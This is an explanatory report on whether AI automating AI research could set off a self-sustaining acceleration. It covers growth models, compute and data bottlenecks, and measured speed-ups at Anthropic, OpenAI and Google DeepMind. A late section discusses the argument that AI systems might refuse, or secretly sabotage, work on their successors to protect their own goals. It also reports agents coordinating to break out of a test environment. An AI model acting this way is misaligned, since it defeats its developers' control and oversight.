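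### How fast and how far

An r above 1 does not tell us how much AI would improve before the acceleration ended. Forethought tried to estimate this with a simulation that begins when AI takes over all the research at one company. For each human researcher, the company now has 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Its stock of chips stays the same from then on. Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

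| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate jump in the speed of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λ, reduced to allow for limited experimental compute | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room left for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Forethought estimated about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years. It put the chances of the same progress in four months at about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year of total progress at recent rates, and Forethought assumes that half of that progress came from more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, software would therefore have to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of total progress.

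Most of the speed in the middle case comes from the immediate jump. With the middle values for r and λ, each doubling of software makes progress only about 3.5% faster, compared with 31% in the example from Chan and colleagues. Forethought also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, which is less than two years' worth of progress at recent rates. From then on progress slows, but from a very high speed.

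Even when r is below 1 from the outset, progress can speed up sharply for a while. With an r of 0.6 and an eightfold jump, and ignoring the limits for simplicity, software goes from doubling every three months to doubling in about eleven days. Each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the pace is back to normal after about 18 months. By then, software has doubled 15 times, which would have taken almost four years at the old rate. The loop fades as the theory predicts, but governments still have to deal with a very sudden change.

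The size of the jump is therefore crucial, and the evidence for it is thin. One source was a survey of just five researchers. Their direct answers imply that software progress would become about 10 times as fast, but their estimates of the separate sources of speed-up imply 28 times. A calculation based on the standard model gave 15. Forethought chose 8 as its middle value, lower than all three estimates, partly because earlier and weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

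The room left for improvement is even more uncertain. Forethought starts from a toy calculation in which training an AI system that can do all AI research takes about 10^28 computing operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. That suggests training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought multiplies this by a further 10,000 to ten billion for ways AI could learn better than people, for example from better-chosen material. It admits this involves a fair amount of guesswork. Its starting value for r also comes from a series of judgement calls, which first raised an estimate of 1.4 to 4 and then cut it to 1.2.

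Forethought ran a second version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of three years' progress in one year was 59%, almost the same as before, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because this version used a higher r and more room for improvement. Based on these forecasts, a burst of progress several times faster than today's looks quite likely, but one thirty times faster looks very unlikely without some fundamentally new approach to AI.

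### Losses and delays

In the standard model, every improvement goes straight back into research. Real improvements can fail in testing, wait for human review or turn out not to work in larger models. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the computer scientist Mikhail Burtsev allows for this with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

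R = χa / σ

The letter a stands for how much an improvement in AI would raise research productivity if none of the gain were lost. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress becomes. Each improvement causes a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, and the effects die out if R is below 1. If AI does all the research and none of the gain is lost, R equals r.

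Suppose a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the gain survives. R is then 0.75, and the effects of each improvement die out. If better automated reviewing raised the surviving share to 80%, R would rise to 1.2 and the loop would amplify itself, even though the AI system was no better at research. A developer's routine work, such as testing and code review, therefore matters as much as the abilities of its best model.

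In the basic version of this model, more staff and compute speed up progress without changing R. So a company can improve its models very fast while R is below 1, and R can rise above 1 without any visible change in pace.

Feedback can speed up AI progress considerably even if it stays below the threshold. Burtsev simulated the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is broadly as capable as people, to superintelligence, which is far more capable. This took 72 years without feedback, 53 years with weak feedback that never reached the threshold, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tested. He chose these settings to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the times are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

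Companies can also push one another over the threshold, for the same reason that software and chips can. If three companies each have a loop with a strength of 0.5, and each gains another 0.3 from the published methods and tools of each of the other two, the total for each company is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, companies that shared their work openly took 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for secretive companies, although the open group put in 20% less effort. Measuring each company's loop separately could therefore miss an acceleration of the whole industry.

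The loop's speed also depends on how long improvements take to return to research. If they take six months and R is 2, an extra advance can at most double in size every six months. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips cannot raise that limit unless it also shortens the delay.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and he shows that whether progress could ever become infinite, as some models predict, depends on it. If no round can take less than a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite too, no matter how large the improvements are. For infinite progress, the rounds must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The earlier thought experiment, which Ord traces to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, meets this condition because each doubling of computer speed takes half as long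 as the last. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

Growth can be finite and still be extreme. Suppose every round takes three months and improves software by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. After one year, the software is more than 30,000 times better. Ord argues that this kind of finite growth is the default when a loop grows faster than exponentially.

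The generation time also poses a problem for the 17-month example. The third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, while a frontier training run can last three months or more. To keep to that schedule, a developer would have to get several doublings out of each run, make the runs much shorter or improve its models without retraining them. Forethought tested a version of its simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. Developers had to use some of their gains to speed up training, but the results barely changed. But this version assumes that training can keep getting shorter. If it cannot go below a few weeks, for example, the acceleration would have to come from larger gains per run.

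### Where the models break down

If the 17-month example continued, all the remaining doublings would take less than two more months, and software quality would become infinite about 19 months after the start. The infinite result is an artefact of the formula. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems one after another and that chips can only run so fast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress, and he compares these models to exponential growth, which often describes the beginning of a process well even though some limit eventually stops the growth. An accelerating model could still be accurate for a few months, and a great deal could happen in that time.

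For the same reason, r must eventually fall below 1. A pocket calculator will never perform as well as a top human expert, however good its software. As programs approach the best that a given amount of computing power allows, the remaining improvements become smaller and harder to find. We don't know how far away this limit is, or whether r will fall gradually or suddenly. r might even rise again for a time. In Burtsev's model, a new scientific idea or model architecture can make further improvements possible and start another period of rapid growth.

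A is also hard to interpret in these models. If software improves only by needing less compute to run, the link to research labour is clear. If it improves by becoming more capable, modellers have to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, which they call a "potentially questionable" assumption. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case more capable AI could accelerate research more than the formula predicts. Ord says that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour but do not model an explosion of intelligence.

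Finally, economists have mostly tested this formula on growth of a few per cent a year. In the example, software doubles every two weeks by the end, and research labour grows just as fast. No field of research on record has expanded at that speed, so we can't check whether λ and β would stay the same.

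## What could hold the loop back?

A loop can fade because improvements become too hard to find, or because research runs short of something extra AI labour cannot supply, such as computing power, data, human judgement or time. The law professor Peter Salib also suggests that capable AI systems might have reason not to build their successors. The most serious objection to a runaway loop is that compute for experiments could run short, and the main study of this question gives two opposite results.

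### Improvements that get harder to find

Whether AI labour can outpace the growing difficulty of research depends on r, the returns to research effort. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that a typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Forethought treats this figure with great caution, and American programmers are a poor proxy for everyone who works on algorithms worldwide.

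Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made more careful estimates for three fields: image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. They compared efficiency gains in each field with the growth of its research community, measured by the number of people publishing papers. Chan and colleagues report that the resulting central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 17-month example in the last section uses averages from this work.

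The uncertainty is large, with 90% intervals for the three fields of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. The data for the other two fields are also compatible with a loop that fades.

Counting authors can bias these estimates in either direction, because some of a field's improvement may come from neighbouring fields. Language models, for instance, rely on a way of connecting network layers that came from image recognition. Suppose the software in a field improves by 60% a year and the number of authors grows by 40%, so that r appears to be 1.5. The true r would be 2 if the whole group of relevant researchers grew by only 30% a year, and 0.75 if it grew by 80%.

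Another problem is that existing estimates measure progress by the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed for inference. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and agent software. Forethought thinks that including these might double r, and that counting new abilities as well as efficiency might double it again. Its best guess for r, before allowing for limited compute, was 1 to 4.

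Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure by counting experimental compute in research effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and compute have each grown about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. The highest estimate they cite for efficiency growth, tenfold a year, would make r equal to 2.1. An r above 1 is therefore plausible but far from established, and all this evidence comes from years in which compute was growing very fast.

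### Compute for experiments

If AI takes over research while the stock of chips stays the same, a company will have vastly more researchers but no more compute for their experiments. How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. A million careful researchers might learn as much from ten experiments as today's staff learn from a thousand, or most of them might just be waiting for chips.

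Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard economic formula:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, is the crucial number. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for research effort to grow without limit. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research effort, however much labour there is. If σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies, and effort keeps growing but more slowly than labour.

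The table applies the formula to a company that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute. Its compute stays fixed while its labour grows.

| σ | Effort with 2× labour | Effort with 10× labour | Effort with 1,000× labour | Progress accelerates if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.5× | improvements get easier to find over time |
| 1 | 1.3× | 2.2× | 10× | r is above 3 |
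| 2 | 1.3× | 3.0× | 126× | r is above 1 |

In the first row, even infinite labour could raise research effort by at most half. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that improvements get easier to find, because if they did, human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

The middle row shows how accounting for compute can push r below 1. If labour provides only a third of research effort, the effective r is a third of the measured one, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.6 and the loop fades. A labour share of one-third is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

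To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Companies bought much more compute per employee as its relative price fell. Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

Their second model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger, an experiment at that size costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout this period. In the baseline model they were taking advantage of cheap compute, but in the second they were paying increasingly more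 for experiments they couldn't do without. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra labour would then be almost useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline σ came out at 0.89, just below the threshold.

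Forethought offers several replies to the compute objection. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or focus on agent software, which needs little compute. And small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

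These replies work better against the baseline model than against the second. If a company uses each efficiency gain to train a better frontier model, an experiment at the new frontier takes as much compute as before. Predicting from small experiments helps, but in Whitfill and Wu's model it removes the ceiling only if researchers keep getting better at it. After allowing for limited compute, Forethought lowered its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the question open.

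Today's research agents may not be good enough for compute to limit them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent eight research topics, three times each, first on older chips and then on much faster ones. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26 with the faster chips. The study concludes that poor experiment design, not compute, was holding the agent back. An agent that designs better experiments might soon need the extra compute.

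### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if the best ideas only help at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the most important ideas have been of this kind. They started from an earlier estimate that pre-training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out where the gains came from.

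First they removed modern features one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of these features had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. This is less than the 21.7 times you get by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap.

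Then they trained both designs at several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the compute levels of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
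| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured in doublings, and both become more valuable as compute grows. *From AGI to ASI* instead attributes most efficiency gains to many small improvements.

The result rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these scaling experiments had 29 million adjustable weights, tiny by current standards, and the study did not test improvements in data or anything invented after 2023. The study also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. But if the result is even roughly right, past estimates of r are too high for a world with fixed compute, because they attribute gains to research that came partly from bigger computers.

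It also exposes a problem with measuring algorithmic progress, because the result depends on the model used for comparison. If a company trained the same kind of modern network every year with increasing compute, its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a standard Transformer.

If compute stopped growing, developers would keep the gains they had already made. Frontier developers have enormous computers, so they could benefit from a new design that works best at that size as soon as someone found it. Such a design could be hard to find, though. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it might even do worse than existing designs in small tests, so researchers would discard it unless they could run a large one.

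If better algorithms depend on growing compute, anything that limits data centres also slows software research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also say the economy might not grow fast enough to keep paying for ever larger investments.

### Running out of data

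Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human demonstrations may also become less useful as AI systems overtake the people giving them. Simply training models on their own output does not solve this, because repeated rounds can make their performance stall or get worse.

Models can still produce useful data if something filters or improves it, as automatic checks already do in mathematics and programming. *From AGI to ASI* compares this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero used extra computation to find better moves than its network would have chosen at once, then trained the network to choose those moves directly. A language model could likewise spend longer on a problem, and its successor could learn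 to give the better answer immediately. Simulations and conversations with users can supply more data.

This probably works well for much of AI research, because agents can try a change and measure whether it helps. But in fields such as biology, feedback from the real world can be slow, noisy and expensive. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop the loop.

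A shortage of good tests might be more serious. Developers need to know whether a new system is better, including at work people can no longer judge. *From AGI to ASI* calls this the evaluation problem and warns that self-improvement might stall or degenerate without a solution. AI can help write tests and check answers, but nobody has shown how to measure general intelligence reliably once it exceeds human ability.

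### Tasks that only people can do

Most research projects combine many kinds of work. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and a fixed number of people had to do the remaining 10%, research could become at most ten times as fast. If people had to do only 1%, the limit would be a hundred times as fast. Running more or cheaper copies of the same AI would not raise either limit.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model. In the model, better technology produces more AI research from each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the strictest case, where every task is indispensable and AI labour is already abundant, only the shrinking share matters. If 1% better technology shrinks that share by 1%, progress accelerates when r is above 1, just as it does under full automation. If it shrinks the share by only 0.5%,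 r has to be above 2. The model leaves out limits on experimental and training compute, so the real threshold could be higher.

The task most likely to remain with humans is what researchers call taste, or knowing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Chan and colleagues reply that automation could advance fast enough to overcome such bottlenecks. Extrapolating from recent trends, they predict that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months. That is some evidence against a permanent barrier, but a project's length is an imperfect guide to how much judgement it requires. They also acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks would slow everything else. A loop can accelerate while humans still do some of the work, as long as their share keeps falling.

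### Months-long training runs

Even with brilliant researchers and plenty of chips, a developer has to wait for each new model to finish training. If each run takes three months, the developer can train only four generations a year.

Developers have some ways around this. They can improve an existing model through post-training or better agent software. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a company that becomes 30 times more efficient at training could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new model. Companies currently choose long runs partly because they lose little by waiting. If a model were likely to be out of date within weeks, they would have a strong reason to finish sooner.

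Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. This conclusion seems right for a moderate acceleration, since a company could make a lot of progress between full training runs. It is less convincing for the most extreme forecasts, in which software doubles every few days. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far companies can shorten training or how much they can gain without it.

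### Would AI refuse to build its successor?

All of these limits assume that AI systems will work on better AI if they can. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many would have good reason not to. People worry that a more capable system might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and a system asked to build its successor would face the same danger.

Salib imagines an AI that maximises the number of paper clips it makes. It builds a more capable AI and gives it an exact copy of this goal. The new AI maximises the number of paper clips that *it* makes, so the two compete for steel, and the original is likely to lose. Even if the original AI writes the goal correctly, the new system might learn dangerous ways of achieving it.

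Whether AI systems would improve themselves depends on the order in which they gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger from a better AI, and making a better AI share their goals. Salib expects systems to recognise the danger before they can prevent it. He predicts that progress would then pause at roughly human level, at least if the AI systems could decide. He also argues that they could cooperate better than people can to resist a race. He concedes that a system might improve itself if it failed to see the danger or had already found a way to align its successor.

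The argument requires an AI to have a lasting goal that a successor could threaten, but not to value survival for its own sake. A system that wants to make paper clips has a reason to avoid being replaced by one that won't make them. An AI that only wants to finish today's programming task loses nothing if a better model replaces it next month. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible, whoever makes them, should welcome a more capable successor with the same aim. A system that reliably follows instructions would build a successor if its developer told it to.

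Current AI development looks more like this last case. People decide to train the next model, and AI systems help because their developers have trained and instructed them to. If one model refused, the company could retrain it, use another or give the work back to its staff.

A system could also resist secretly, for example by sabotaging experiments. That might slow the loop, but only because the developer had lost control of its research. Coordination between AI systems is plausible. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board. They were breaking out of their test environment, not trying to prevent the development of better AI. Governments should not count on AI systems to slow their own improvement.

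### How experiments could settle the compute question

Company records cannot easily show whether compute limits research, because successful companies hire more people and buy more chips at the same time. Even within a single agent's work, cause and effect are hard to separate. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared runs by the same agent and model and found that those using more of their computing budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. But an agent may keep going because its search is already going well, so the extra compute might not have caused the higher score.

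A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. σ would be high if teams with more labour advanced much faster on the same compute, and low if they did so only when they also got more compute. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials.

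Doing this with human researchers would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI agents instead. It would be even cheaper for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice of both. But doubling is a weak test, because in the table above twice the labour multiplies research effort by only 1.2 to 1.3 whatever σ is, and no manager could reliably estimate so small a difference. A thousand times the labour multiplies it by between 1.5 and 126, depending on σ, but only experiments with AI agents could vary labour that much.

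*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, shows what such an experiment might look like. One AI agent chooses experiments and interprets the results, while another writes and runs the code. The first agent must get the best score it can with 40 hours on one high-end chip. An experimenter could randomly vary that budget and the number of agents sharing it.

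Small tasks like this would still not show what happens at the frontier. To find out, someone would have to test improvements from small experiments in larger and larger training runs. If most of the gains held up, Whitfill and Wu's baseline model would look more realistic. If the gains shrank, or if the most valuable ideas showed up only in the largest runs, limited compute would slow the loop much more. Only a few companies have enough chips to run the largest tests, and they have little reason to publish the results.

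## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

At the leading companies, AI now does much more of the work, and staff report getting far more done. Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to improve faster as a result, but it comes mainly from Anthropic, and most of it is not public. Having AI do more of the work does not guarantee that staff get more done, and getting more done does not guarantee faster AI progress. If writing code was never what held a company back, for example, AI could write nearly all of its code without making its models improve any faster.

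### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing put the share for September above 90%. The May figure counts lines of production code that the company's records attribute to Claude. It is probably a little low, because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. The larger problem is that the figure counts all lines equally, although ten lines that fix a training method can matter more than a thousand lines of routine tests.

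OpenAI said in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it cannot exceed 100%, and Cunningham and colleagues think spending on this inference is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The increase shows that OpenAI now considers AI labour worth many more chips, but it doesn't show how much extra research those chips produced.

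In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure AI's part in the whole research process. It used a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did.

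By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it with full autonomy.

Claude was judging its own work, which is the obvious weakness of these ratings. If they are right, and Claude did its 26% of the work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

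Google DeepMind's figures show how much the choice of measure matters. According to the news site Decrypt, the company reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

### How much more research gets done

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The securities filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. The two figures may not cover exactly the same code, but either way it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive in three months. Anthropic said even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

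Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had chosen to put this work off, so counting it as four years of research saved would exaggerate its value.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

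METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on productivity. In a 2025 METR study, AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

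Reported gains are still rising quickly. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. Cunningham and colleagues sensibly consider the size of the gains in such surveys hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

Writing code faster would speed up research less if AI could not identify which experiments were worth running. In the comparison of research decisions described earlier, Claude often suggested a better step where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, but rarely where the researcher had chosen well. AI that catches bad decisions could save researchers a lot of wasted effort, but the comparison is weak evidence that AI could set the direction of research.

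### Whether capabilities improve faster

Faster research matters for the feedback loop only if it produces better models sooner. The most common measure of model capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models.

The most detailed study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot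 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates behind this conclusion:

| How METR analysed the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Range across other methods | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

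METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. Readers largely have to take this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR accepted no payment for the work and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

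*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) proposes a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration. The Epoch index for the best models available began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's models improved faster. That year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited the speedup to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have sped up because of the same advance in training, a year later.

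*METR Time Horizons* supports this explanation with a different measure. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026. The essay attributes the faster growth to heavier spending on reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer expand so fast.

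METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can make faster progress by moving the same compute to a better method. The shape of the data is also ambiguous. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that it fits quite well with a one-off jump at the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that people who see only a jump could defend that view using the released models, but that the unreleased ones contradict it.

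Anthropic has probably sped up, though perhaps by less than a factor of two, and there is not enough public evidence to tell how much of this is due to AI. Its pace over time should help to separate the explanations. That pace should level off, as OpenAI's did, if the cause was better reasoning training, but keep rising as the models improve if the cause is AI labour.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*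 (2026). He also credited it with the lab's faster pace of releases, according to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

These statements are compatible. If advances are getting harder to find, AI can contribute a lot to each one without making them come faster. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October result deserves more weight than an interview because it rests on a measured trend, although Google's pace may have changed since then.

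Companies may also describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

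The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Disagreements like this are one reason for proposals to make such reporting compulsory.

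### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Even a genuine doubling would not prove that the acceleration can sustain itself. As explained earlier, a weak loop can give progress a large push and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's strength by asking how much a better model would have to help researchers for the acceleration to continue. Their calculation has three steps:

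1. They put r, the returns to research effort, at about 1, so 1% more effort eventually produces about 1% better efficiency.
2. Data on past models suggest that 1% better efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 0.065 points. Gaining one whole point therefore takes about 15% better efficiency.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must lead to at least one more. A model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

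Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. The two models are 16 points apart. They assumed that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of this period and, based on reports from Anthropic's staff, made them four times as productive by the end. That works out to growth of about 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration over this period, but is probably getting stronger.

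Small changes to the assumptions can reverse this result:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| r is 2.1, based on the highest estimate of efficiency growth | 7% | 9% |
| Human and AI labour make up only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Staff were only twice as productive after 12 points, and the last 4 points doubled that again | 15% | 19% over the last 4 points |

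The 15% figure depends mainly on r, which remains very uncertain. It also assumes that better algorithms help at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important ones helped large models much more than small ones.

The 9% is even less reliable. It is based on a survey that Cunningham and colleagues think very likely overstates the gain. The staff surveyed were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to a different model, Opus 4.8. And an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. As the last row shows, if AI was of little use to researchers until late 2025, most of the gain came from the latest models.

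The newer reports of a twelvefold gain would put Anthropic above the threshold if its internal models score less than 18 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and below it if the difference is larger. So the calculation is useful for showing what companies would need to measure, but we can't yet use it to determine which side of the threshold they are on.

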